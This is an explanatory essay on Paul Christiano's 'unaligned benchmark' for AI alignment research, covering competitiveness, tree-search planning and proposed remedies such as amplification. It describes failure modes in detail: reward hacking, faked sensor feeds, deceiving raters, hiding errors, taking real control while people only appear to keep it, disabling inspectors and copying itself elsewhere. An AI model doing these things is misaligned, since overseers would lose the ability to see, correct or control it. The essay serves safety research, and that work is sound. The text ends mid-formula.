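# The Unaligned Benchmark: The System That Aligned AI Was Asked to Match

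## What it means for an aligned AI system to be competitive

The unaligned benchmark is a design for a powerful AI system that the computer scientist Paul Christiano described in 2018 to give AI safety researchers a specific design to compare their own against. He expected the system to be very capable and probably unsafe. He thought anyone proposing a safer design should try to show that it can do nearly as much at nearly the same cost.

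Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its output. He still considers alignment unsolved. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cites "the continued difficulty of alignment" among his reasons for fearing a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term.

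### Aligned, and also useful

Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compares such a system to a devoted human assistant. Suppose the assistant buys apples, believing the boss likes them, when the boss actually prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because the purchase, though mistaken, was an honest attempt to do what the boss wanted. Knowing the boss's tastes better would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

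Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", and the first problem is the word "trying". He thinks it is a mistake to infer a machine's motives from the objective it was trained on, and he gives humans as a counterexample. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, yet most people do not try to maximise their number of descendants.

The definition covers motives but not ability, so a perfectly aligned system can be nearly worthless. Christiano remarked in 2017 that avoiding unsafe AI is easy if one is willing to build a spreadsheet instead. To limit how much one gives up for safety, there is a separate requirement that an aligned system be *competitive*, meaning nearly as capable, and as cheap to build and run, as the best system anyone could make without regard to safety.

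### Reinforcement learning in a greenhouse

Christiano's arguments about capable AI mostly concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical score called the *reward*. Suppose a grower has a computer control a greenhouse heater from six in the evening until midnight. Every hour, the computer turns the heater on or leaves it off. It earns 1 point if the thermometer reads between 18 and 24 °C at the end of the hour, and loses 0.2 points for fuel if the heater ran.

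The *policy* is the part of the computer's program that chooses the next action based on what it has observed, such as the temperature, the time and perhaps the weather forecast. In his lecture slides *The Problem of AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah describes the task as finding a policy that maximises expected reward for a given reward function. In training, the computer runs through many nights, and after each one the learning algorithm raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores.

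Now suppose the greenhouse is at 21 °C at six o'clock. Over the next hour, the temperature would rise by 2 degrees with the heater on and stay the same with it off. From seven onwards there is a hard frost, and the greenhouse loses 1 degree an hour with the heater on and 4 degrees with it off. Heating at six looks wasteful because the greenhouse is already warm enough. If the computer makes the best choices it can after that first hour, the rest of the night goes as follows.

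| Hour ending | Heater on at six: temperature, reward | Heater off at six: temperature, reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 pm | 23 °C, 0.8 | 21 °C, 1.0 |
| 8 pm | 22 °C, 0.8 | 20 °C, 0.8 |
| 9 pm | 21 °C, 0.8 | 19 °C, 0.8 |
| 10 pm | 20 °C, 0.8 | 18 °C, 0.8 |
| 11 pm | 19 °C, 0.8 | 14 °C, 0 (heater off) |
| Midnight | 18 °C, 0.8 | 10 °C, 0 (heater off) |
| Total | 4.8 | 3.4 |

A *value function* estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation. At seven o'clock, a greenhouse at 23 °C has a value of 4.0 points and one at 21 °C has a value of 2.4. The computer can use these values to make the right choice at six without working through the night again, because 0.8 + 4.0 is more than 1.0 + 2.4.

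The computer can find such numbers with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the computer will observe after given actions. Once the model has been trained on data from enough frosty nights, the computer can test a plan in the model instead of on the real tomatoes. This is called model-based reinforcement learning. Six on-or-off decisions make 64 possible plans, few enough to try them all. But a week of hourly decisions makes more than 10^50, so the computer must search selectively.

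Tree search treats the plans as branches that fork at every decision. In *Monte Carlo tree search*, the program follows a branch that has scored well or one that it has hardly explored. The world model predicts the states along that branch, the value function scores the last one, and the program uses that score to update its estimate of every choice that led there. After many rounds, the program takes the first step of the most promising plan, observes what happens, and searches again.

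All of this machinery optimizes a score that is only a stand-in for what the grower wants, which is living plants. If the computer also controls a fan, it may find that blowing warm air straight at the thermometer earns a perfect score while the back rows freeze. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues including Christiano, lists such *reward hacking* among the accidents that come from a wrong objective function. More search makes this accident more likely, because a planner that looks at more plans has more chances to find one that misuses the fan.

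A grower could patch the greenhouse problem by adding more thermometers, but for harder tasks nobody knows how to write down the right score. According to Shah's slides, specifications get much harder to supply as tasks get more complex. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) therefore proposes learning the reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it. The difficulty now lies in getting good feedback and in whatever the learned reward fails to capture.

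### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Christiano argued that researchers should study this problem for "prosaic AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) built by extending known machine-learning methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the research on aligning such systems. The phrase is easy to misread as a description of the alignment methods, but as Richard Ngo notes in *What just happened?* (2026), Christiano meant "[prosaic AI] alignment".

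Christiano's example was a company with no human managers, consisting of software trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. With powerful enough learning, such a company might outcompete human firms at making and selling goods. It might also become better at influencing government policy, or at extorting and manipulating people, since these too can raise profits. This need not be a disaster at first. The shareholders can collect the gains as long as they control the company's computers and its reward signal, and the public can benefit as long as the law can restrain the company. Christiano worried about what happens when such companies become much more powerful than their owners and the police. Profit is easy to measure and therefore easy to train on, but he knew of no comparable way to train a system to act on the shareholders' actual wishes, let alone everyone else's.

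The argument does not require the company to want profit. Christiano has since granted that training need only produce a policy that earns a lot of reward in situations like those it was trained on. The example leaves open what the policy would pursue in other situations, which arguably makes it worse.

Christiano argued in 2016 that this work could begin before anyone had such a system, because the missing details hardly mattered yet. No one had an alignment method that would work under even one set of assumptions about those details, so finding one would be progress. He also estimated the most that researchers could gain by waiting. Suppose the right method depends entirely on some unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has a one in four chance of being correct. Researchers who assume that possibility now lose at most a factor of four in expected efficiency compared with those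 who know the answer. He also thought the chance of prosaic AGI was appreciable, above 10%.

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematical foundations of AI, held that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that no solution exists, because that requires ruling out every approach anyone might think of. He added that if the pessimists were right, clearly demonstrating it would be useful, because the world would then know to rely on political agreement instead.

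Ngo is scathing about much of the research that followed, but he thinks events have vindicated the intuition that AGI would be prosaic. He objects that Christiano's framing left out the possibility that developers build AGI by ordinary methods and then need a deep understanding of intelligence to align it. This seems a fair criticism of how Christiano divided up the options, but the profit-seeking company remains as much of a problem as before.

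### Secure, competitive, scalable

Caution alone might not be enough. Developers could agree to deploy only weakened systems that they can control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage. If the systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could overtake the majority who kept the agreement. So Christiano wanted alignment methods that would leave little reason to defect. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), he asked for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable, and he expected most research programmes to fail.

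*Secure* means that the method should hold up even in the least convenient circumstances, including ones chosen to expose its weak points. Christiano asked that a bad input never cause the system to start actively trying to harm people, at least while people still control its hardware and training. He did not ask for good performance on every input, which is impossible. Testing alone cannot establish that a method is secure, so a secure method also needs an argument for why it works.

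A *scalable* method keeps working as the learning underneath it becomes much more powerful. The greenhouse reward does not scale, because it works well enough only until the planner is capable of finding the trick with the fan. Christiano thought this requirement probably ruled out any approach in which people write the reward function by hand.

The benchmark grew out of an earlier demand that aligned AI be *competitive*. Ideally, aligned systems would be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. Developers should not need extra engineering for each new application, or much more data or computation, and the alignment method should not dictate which machine-learning techniques they use.

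Under Christiano's test, an alignment strategy succeeds if the additional resources it needs are *sublinear*, meaning that the fraction of resources used for alignment research and extra run-time computation falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If C is the total resources used for a system and A(C) is the part used for alignment, the test is that A(C)/C approaches 0 as C grows. This is more exact than "just as efficient", which, taken literally, would rule out any method that needs additional resources.

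Suppose, for illustration, that the overhead of alignment equals the square root of total computation. A system that uses 10,000 units then uses 100 of them for alignment, or 1%. At 100 million units, the overhead is 10,000 units, or only 0.01%, so a developer would gain almost nothing by leaving alignment out. Even a small fixed percentage, such as 5%, fails the test, because the overhead at 100 million units is 5 million and the incentive to skip alignment doesn't shrink as systems grow.

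Because the test concerns a limit, a method can pass it and still have a large overhead at any realistic scale. Suppose the overhead is C divided by the base-10 logarithm of C. Its share falls towards zero, so the method passes. But the share is 25% at 10,000 units and 12.5% at 100 million, and it reaches 1% only at 10^100 units, which no one will ever have. The 5% method is much better for a developer who has to decide this year. A falling share is therefore some evidence that a method has a future, but very little evidence that a company would adopt it now.

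### Why ask for so much

Christiano gave two arguments for competitiveness, and they are quite different in kind.

One argument for making aligned AI competitive is that developers could otherwise gain an advantage by defecting. No developer can safely adopt a less efficient alignment method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could in principle require every developer to accept the loss of efficiency. Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, where a state that held its industry back would risk falling behind a less careful rival. He did expect society to give up some efficiency for safety, but a larger sacrifice would be harder to agree on, so he wanted technical researchers to keep it small.

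How much competitiveness matters depends on how close the competition is. A developer far ahead of everyone else could use a safe system even if it were slow and expensive. Christiano considered such a lead unlikely, and expected that when the first very capable AI was developed, the world would already be full of AI that was almost as good. Even if rivalry didn't force anyone to hurry, he guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain, because people would still want to be richer next year.

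The other argument is Christiano's view that a stricter standard makes it easier for researchers to stay honest with themselves. It is fairly easy to tell that a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to say how far an uncompetitive one falls short. Suppose a safety rule forbids the greenhouse computer to look more than one hour ahead. The rule clearly may lower the score, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing the weather. It lowers the score by 1.4 points out of 4.8, nearly a third, on the frosty night, and by nothing on a mild night when the greenhouse stays warm by itself. Designers of an alignment method that bans some technique are in the same position, because they do not know how much future AI will depend on that technique. They can easily persuade themselves that the loss will probably be tolerable.

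This second argument would survive even if the first failed. Someone might believe that governments will manage to coordinate, and that society can therefore live with a considerable loss of efficiency, and still want researchers to aim for no loss because the aim is easier to check. (Whether aligned systems really need parity is a matter of dispute, and Christiano himself allowed that all three demands together might prove impossible to meet.)

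The aim is easier to check, however, only if there is a system to compare against, and nobody can run "the best AI that anyone could build by any means." Nobody knows how good it would be, and the answer changes whenever someone improves the methods. A score of 3.4 in the greenhouse looks less respectable once we know that an unrestricted planner would have scored 4.8 on the same night. General-purpose AI had no such second score. In 2018 Christiano supplied a stand-in by describing one particular design, a planner that searches through predicted futures for those that people would rate highly, in enough detail that a proposed alternative could be found to perform worse.

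## The 2018 benchmark: how the system works and how it fails

The planner Christiano described in March 2018 works much like the greenhouse computer. The main differences are that people's ratings replace the thermometer score and that the owner can use the planner on anything it can observe and act on. The planner has three learned parts, which train at the same time.

Training on the system's own history adjusts the world model to give the highest possible probability to the observations that followed each series of actions. Christiano remarked that this isn't really a good way to train such a model, but he kept it because his argument didn't depend on it. One likely weakness is that training rewards better predictions of the shadows on the greenhouse floor as much as better predictions of whether the plants survive.

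The reward function scores predicted futures. People score sequences of actions together with the observations that the world model predicts, and a network learns to predict their scores. The raters see the sequences that the system currently rates highest, so they spend their effort on the plans it is most likely to carry out.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an earlier method of this kind. People compared pairs of video clips, and the system learned a reward function from their choices. About 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The clips showed what the robot had already done, whereas people in the 2018 design rate events that have not happened yet.

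The remaining part is a policy paired with a value function. Christiano asked for a small *discount rate*, which means later rewards count only slightly less than immediate ones. He gave no figure, but at 0.1% a day, for example, a reward a hundred days away would keep about 90% of its value, so the system has reason to make plans whose rewards are months away.

### Searching in training and again in use

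Christiano borrowed the training method, roughly, from AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A Monte Carlo tree search then explores lines of play, favoring moves to which the network gave high probabilities. After 800 simulated lines, the program picks a move with probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

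Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search, having looked ahead, visits it 60% of the time. Training then pushes the network's figure up towards 60%. It also pushes the estimated result towards the real result of the game. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is the real result, v the network's estimate of it, π(a) the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and p(a) the probability that the network gave it. The next search starts from the improved network and gets further in the same number of steps. In Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), which discusses AlphaZero's predecessor, the network is always chasing a moving target, because each improvement in the network also improves the search that it is learning to imitate.

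The benchmark runs the same loop as AlphaZero but relies on learned estimates. AlphaZero knew the rules perfectly, and every training game ended in a definite result. Christiano's system uses a learned world model in place of the rules and a learned reward function in place of the final result. Its value function learns to predict the value that the search arrived at, which is itself an estimate. A bad chess search eventually leads to a lost game, but the benchmark can check its search only against other estimates until people rate more futures or new observations come in.

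Once trained, the system searches again whenever it has to act, using the policy to propose branches and the value function to evaluate where they lead. AlphaZero did the same in its matches, searching for a minute per move.

Results in chess show why such a design might be formidable. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on some 5,000 specialised chips, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its advantage came from having learned which few lines of play were worth examining.

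Christiano thought it plausible that his system, with very powerful networks, could decisively outcompete humans, because it could search intelligently for long sequences of actions that people would rate highly. The raters don't have to know how to do the job. A grower who could never work out a heating schedule for a whole season can still recognise a good crop. But Christiano did not say how powerful the networks would have to be, and he acknowledged that the system would need many more details to work well. AlphaZero planned using the rules of chess, so its success doesn't show that a learned model of the world could be good enough to plan with.

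### Futures that only look good

Christiano claimed that the system would cause bad outcomes even if it faithfully pursued high ratings. As it improves, people can no longer follow the reasons for its actions. They can then judge a plan just by whether its predicted results look good, and the observations show them only a small part of the world.

Suppose the grower has gone away for the summer and rates plans by what the greenhouse camera is expected to show. A plan scores high if healthy plants will appear on the screen. The computer can make them appear by growing tomatoes, which takes months of light and water, or by playing back last year's recording. Christiano expected the second kind of plan to be much easier to find, because far fewer constraints apply to what reaches a sensor than to what the world is like.

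OpenAI saw a small version of this in 2017. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. That worked because the trick was simple and someone noticed it. Christiano expected a capable planner to find tricks that are much harder to notice, such as cooperating with an outside attacker who later corrupts the sensor, or setting up a copy of itself on another server to arrange the corruption from there. Even people who carefully read the list of planned actions might see nothing wrong.

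*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines almost the same design through the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. The SmartVault predicts what its camera will show and searches for actions whose predicted results people would rate highly. The plan it finds may leave a fake diamond in front of a working camera. One remedy is to install many cameras that watch each other. Christiano, Cotra and Xu thought this sensible but unsatisfying, because it might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan and the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. Sending someone to look amounts to adding one more sensor, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report.

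*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees no errors and assumes that all went well will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one. Let G be the true value of a course of events, and G_obs the value that the rater expects, given what the rater saw. Training on the ratings produces a policy that maximises G_obs. If this policy has a lower G than the best one available, it must make raters overestimate its results by more than the best policy would (*deceptive inflation*), give up some true value to stop raters from underestimating its results (*overjustification*), or both. An example of overjustification is a greenhouse computer that keeps its lamps on all night so that the camera can always see the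 plants.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also makes an exception for a rater who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the policy behaves, since that rater would not be misled. But such a rater could give correct feedback without looking at the observations, so the exception is little help to raters who need them.

### Rewarding control, or rewarding good outcomes

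Christiano considered asking raters to reward futures in which people remain in control, with accurate information and the ability to change course. This might work better than rewarding futures that merely look appealing, but raters can at best tell whether people seem to be in control and feel that they are. Even when everyone involved is human, it is already very hard to establish whether the information is accurate and whether anyone is faithfully carrying out people's instructions.

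Even a small gap between real and apparent control would matter, because real control would help the planner keep favourable observations coming for years. So the highest-rated plans will tend to be those in which the system takes real control while people still appear to have it.

Raters could look further ahead, to when people try to use their control, and check whether they get what they want. The raters would then be judging whether the outcome is good, which is the other approach Christiano considered and the judgment that rewarding control was meant to avoid. They would have to evaluate something as large as the whole world, perhaps far in the future, after people have made many decisions about what kind of world to have. Christiano was "quite confident" that a world that looks appealing on a screen is different from a good one, and he expected the gap to grow.

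This argument is much less worrying for short jobs, because the grower comes home in September, finds the dead plants, and rates the next plan accordingly. The argument is strongest if the system could have gained enough influence by September to also control what happens when the grower returns.

### How search finds a fake

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the plans available to the greenhouse computer fakes the camera feed, and that these plans always score highest. If the computer draws N plans at random and picks the highest-rated one, it picks a fake whenever the draw includes one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^N. This probability is about 1% for 100 plans and almost 100% for 100,000.

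Suppose also that honest plans produce harvests spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that each plan's rating equals its harvest. A fake plan gets a rating of 100 and produces nothing.

| Plans compared | Chance of picking a fake | Average rating of the chosen plan | Average harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.9 | 90.4 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 100.0 | 36.8 |
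| 100,000 | 99.995% | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Comparing 100 plans almost doubles the grower's expected harvest. After that, searching further improves little on the best honest plan and mainly turns up a fake. The average rating never falls, so a grower who watches only the ratings has no reason to stop.

The grower can't remove the danger by searching fewer plans without also losing capability. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 is instead an honest way to double the crop. A search of 100 plans again has about a 1% chance of finding one, and a search of 100,000 almost certainly will. The search finds rare plans with high ratings, whatever the reason for the rating. A developer who keeps the search small enough to avoid the fake plan therefore gives up the honest one too, which a less careful competitor may find.

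Even a small search can have the effect of a large one if the policy repeatedly learns from it. Suppose the computer compares only 100 plans at a time, and training makes the policy imitate the winners perfectly. After one round, about 1% of the plans the policy proposes are fakes. After two rounds it is 63%, and after three it is practically all of them, because three rounds of 100 are equivalent to a single search through a million plans. In real training, the imitation is less perfect and people rate the most promising plans along the way, but their ratings help only if they can recognise a fake. Christiano had written in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment".

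Tree search offers some protection against ordinary mistakes. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaZero averages its evaluations over many positions, so random errors tend to cancel out, whereas conventional chess search passes the largest errors up to the final decision. A convincing fake gets past this protection because the estimates along its branch are all wrong in the same direction.

The collapse in the table depends on the assumption that a fake beats every honest plan. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare picking the best of many samples to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. They prove that, under fairly common conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as the number of samples grows or reverses exactly once. It may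 rise and then fall, as the harvest does, or keep rising.

Experiments with simulated robot arms show a milder version of the problem. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a robot's policy propose several short movements. A simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the best. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator and, in one test, also discarded every movement it predicted to be unsafe. On the same set of decisions, this procedure still selected an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The filter missed all of these because it relied on the simulator's incorrect predictions.

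On average, though, more search helped a little. Over all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 with a faulty simulator raised the share of runs that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, and reduced the share with safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, violations fell to 4.5%, so the simulator's errors prevented most of the safety improvement that search could have produced. More search made results much worse in tasks that the researchers picked to show this effect. In one task that involved placing a banana, violations rose from 40% to 80% as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 50.

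These errors were in the predicted physics, which is equivalent to having a faulty world model, a problem Christiano left off his list. Bakshi and Bose (2026), whom Khattar and colleagues cite, studied a case closer to his design. They found that planning with a reward function learned from human preferences could reduce the true return by up to 76%.

### Scores for things nobody has rated

Even if people always rated futures correctly, the reward function would be a network's prediction of their ratings, which may be badly wrong for futures unlike any they rated. Christiano pointed to *adversarial examples*, inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model produce wrong outputs. He expected a learned reward function to behave just as strangely on unfamiliar observations and to give some bad outcomes extremely high scores.

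It would also give some outcomes scores that are much too low, but these don't cancel out the scores that are too high, because the planner looks for high scores. Christiano added that to produce very strange observations, a system needs a lot of control over what reaches its sensors, and therefore over its surroundings. Perhaps some pattern of coloured light on the camera would score higher than any tomato plant. The computer can produce it only if it controls the lamps and nobody opens the door at the wrong moment. So even if the errors are random, the ones the planner can reach tend to be in situations where it has already gained a lot of influence.

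The obvious fix is to show people the strange prediction, let them give it a low score, and train the reward function on that score. Christiano thought this might well work, and that serious trouble would arise only if the reward function proved very hard to fix. In that case, developers might instead make it increasingly hard for the system to alter its own observations. Each new barrier would rule out the easier methods, until training eventually produced a system that could alter its observations only by physically overpowering people.

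### Wrong goals that training doesn't reveal

Even with a perfect reward function, we wouldn't know what the policy and value function had learned from it. Training only requires them to perform well in the situations it includes, and very many different networks would do that. For example, one greenhouse policy might aim for ripe tomatoes and another for red patches in the camera image. Both may do equally well while the grower plants red varieties, but the second would do worse if the grower switched to a yellow one.

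Christiano described how such goals might arise. At first the networks encode nothing useful, but they then pick up a jumble of rules of thumb that go along with high ratings. If the networks are powerful enough, they begin to reason about outcomes, working backwards from whatever those rules mark as valuable. Because what people want is complicated, Christiano thought it quite likely that training would produce a jumble of goals more easily than an exact understanding of human wishes. He cited human evolution and past experience with deep learning as evidence.

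More training would improve the system's understanding of what people want. The policy may come to pursue what people want, or it may keep some other goal and use its better understanding to appear helpful, because that earns a high score. Christiano expected some of both. The general problem was later called *inner alignment*. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains it as the worry that a model that plans or searches internally may have an objective systematically different from the one it was trained on.

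In this design, the policy and value function guide the search when the system acts. If they favor the wrong outcomes, the system can use all of its planning ability to pursue them. A less capable system with the same goal would do less damage.

A world model that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must in some sense contain the fact of the tampering. Christiano and colleagues considered training an additional network, the *reporter*, to answer questions about such facts, using cases easy enough for people to know the answers. But a reporter could pass this training by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. Its answers would match an honest reporter's on the easy cases and differ only where the video fools people, which is where the owner of the diamond needs the truth.

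*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is perfect. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the network as well.

Christiano worried that many systems with wrong goals would fail together, which would be harder to handle than failures in one system at a time. An attacker might feed them inputs unlike anything in their training, and each compromised system could then attack others, as a computer virus does. Systems could also fail together without an attacker. As AI systems gain influence, they change the world, so the conditions they operate in become less like those they were trained in. Some systems fail, and the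 resulting disorder moves the rest even further from their training conditions.

The result would look like a conflict between people and the systems they had built. If those systems already had important responsibilities, or were much more intelligent than people without AI help, Christiano thought there might be no way to recover. He still believed his research had a chance of producing a system that was nearly as good as the benchmark and would not do anything terrible.

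## What a safe version must match, and how the cost is counted

Christiano wanted a safe version that would plan the same way as the benchmark but have its parts trained differently. The world model and the reward function would both come from *iterated amplification*, in which a person judges hard cases with the help of many copies of the model being trained. This was meant to deal with futures that only look good. The policy would also be trained on the worst situations anyone could find for it, to deal with wrong goals that ordinary training doesn't reveal.

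### Amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method and tests it on small puzzles. In one of them, 64 people sit in numbered seats, and whenever a bell rings they all move according to a fixed list. The model has to work out where the person in seat 5 will be after, say, 32 bells.

The expert who trains the model can look up single moves and knows that 32 bells are the same as 16 bells followed by another 16. At first the model's answers are random, so the expert can work out only two bells, by looking up two moves. The model learns to give those answers directly. The expert can then work out four bells by asking the model two questions about two bells, and the model learns those answers as well. After five rounds, the model can answer for 32 bells.

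In *amplification*, the expert and several copies of the model work together to answer a question that the model could not answer alone. In *distillation*, the model learns to produce the team's answer by itself. In practice, the two happen at the same time, so the model always learns from a team slightly better than it is. The finished model may use a quite different shortcut instead of halving, because the halving only served to produce training examples.

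AlphaZero learns from its own search in much the same way, but amplification has no outside score, such as a game's result. Its goal is contained in how a person divides up a question and combines the answers.

A city choosing between two transit designs can't look up which is better, and waiting for the results could take ten years. One copy of the model could estimate construction costs, another could identify the passengers each design serves badly, and a third could look for risks. A person then decides how much each consideration matters, and the model learns these value judgments along with everything else. The team can be very inefficient, because the model still has something to learn even if ten copies do only 10% better than one.

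In the greenhouse, a grower with such a team could judge a plan by more than its predicted video. The grower could ask whether the plan uses enough water to grow tomatoes and whether any step touches the camera's software, and the copies could divide those questions further. The team would then give a low rating to a plan that replays a recording, because it would understand what the plan does. This can work only if the team knows what the planner knows. The team therefore needs to be able to ask about the facts in the world model, which is a reason to use amplification for the world model too.

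With perfect training, the model would imitate an enormous tree of people who consult other people. If everyone in the tree asks five questions and the questions go ten levels deep, the lowest level has nearly ten million people. No one could employ that many people, so the approach depends on whether a network can learn to do what the tree would do.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. Their model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, but needed about twice as much computation per question. The team ran its networks between 3 and 10 times to produce each training example, and the model then trained on that example about ten times, so producing the examples took about as much computation as training on them. The expert answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per puzzle, because a second network learned to imitate the expert's way of dividing up questions.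 Ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers.

These are good results for puzzles that split neatly into smaller ones. But the expert was a short hand-written program, so the experiments don't show whether people can divide up a real task like the transit comparison, or what resources that would take.

### Training for the worst case

Christiano's remedy for wrong goals starts by requiring the policy to do well on average, but only to behave *acceptably* on any single input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* counts honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest as acceptable. A greenhouse computer behaves acceptably if it misjudges the frost and loses the crop, but not if it locks the grower out.

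During training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the policy behave unacceptably, and the policy is penalised for each one found. Some inputs are easy to recognise but very hard to produce. Christiano's example is a policy that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge. An adversary that can't factor the number can't show the policy that input, but the policy may well come across the factors once someone publishes them.

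So Christiano proposed letting the adversary merely describe an input, for example as "one that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such a description is called a *pseudo-input*. An overseer then has to judge what the policy would do in a situation that nobody can create, probably by looking inside the network. The designers also have to restrict what the adversary may describe, because no policy could pass if "an input that would make you want to kill everyone" were allowed.

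### What had to be true

The safe version could keep up with the benchmark only if three things were true:

- People working with copies of the model can break down any task that the benchmark can do.
- Training by amplification costs little more than ordinary training.
- Learning to behave acceptably everywhere is not much harder than learning the task itself.

Running costs were less of a worry, because the finished system is an ordinary trained network that can answer without the team.

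Nobody had proved any of the three, and the first looks the most doubtful. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that some tasks may need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. A model that imitates the tree would then fail at them however well it was trained. Hubinger calls this a failure of *performance competitiveness*. He uses *training competitiveness* for the separate question of whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the model without losing that lead. This test is easier to pass than Christiano's because the careful developer can start ahead.

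How far tasks can be broken down was still an open question in 2026. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that dividing a hard research problem is likely to leave some pieces that experts still disagree about. One such piece is judging how much a particular experiment shows about whether a model is scheming. If the overseer gets that piece wrong, every conclusion that rests on it may be wrong too.

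For the system to be safe, three more things had to be true:

- A person who coordinates many well-meaning copies does not end up with a team that pursues something else.
- Distillation does not introduce new goals.
- Worst-case training catches every kind of input on which the policy would do something terrible.

These were also unproved. One reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the scheme. Christiano named the difficulty of worst-case training as one of the most likely reasons aligning prosaic AI might be impossible.

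*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique from March 2018, objects that no concrete setup makes the whole scheme work at once. The conditions seem to conflict. For example, smaller questions are easier to answer safely, but some tasks may not divide into questions that small.

### A box that finds the best program

In June 2019 Christiano simplified the problem until he could count the cost of a design exactly. Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019) imagines a magic box called Opt. The box takes a program U that gives a score to every string of n bits, and returns the string with the highest score:

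Opt(U) = argmax U(x), over all strings x of n bits.

Using the box takes n times as much computation as evaluating U once, whereas trying every string takes 2^n times as much. For 30-bit strings, that is 30 evaluations instead of about a billion, and for 1,000-bit strings, 1,000 instead of more than 10^300. Christiano accepted that no real method could save this much computation for every U. Designers therefore have to treat the box as sealed and can choose only what to put into it.

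Since a string of bits can encode a program, Opt can also find programs. The unaligned system's designers first collect data from many sensors, including one that carries a reward signal, and use Opt to find a program, called the world model, that predicts the data well. Then they use Opt to find the policy that earns the most reward when it interacts with the world model. If the system plans far ahead and the reward signal is hard to tamper with, the policy may competently acquire influence to earn more reward.

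Christiano wanted an aligned system that could acquire influence as effectively as the unaligned one, but would follow people's instructions and use that influence to give them security and time to grow wiser. Ideally, its proportional overhead would fall towards zero as the programs became more complex, much as in his 2017 test, though at worst he would accept a constant factor.

### The price of a chain

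Suppose each evaluation takes c units of compute. A call to Opt then takes nc, and the benchmark's two calls take 2nc. Amplification needs a series of models, each helping to oversee the next. If each model needs a separate call of the same size, T calls take Tnc, which is T/2 times the benchmark's compute, so twenty calls take ten times as much. If harder tasks need longer chains, the overhead has no upper limit, and the design fails even the looser target.

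In the comments on the post, Christiano suggested a cheaper chain to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has often questioned his proposals. Suppose that copies of an n/2-bit policy oversee the n-bit policy, copies of an n/4-bit policy oversee the n/2-bit one, and so on. The calls then cost

nc × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) < 2nc,

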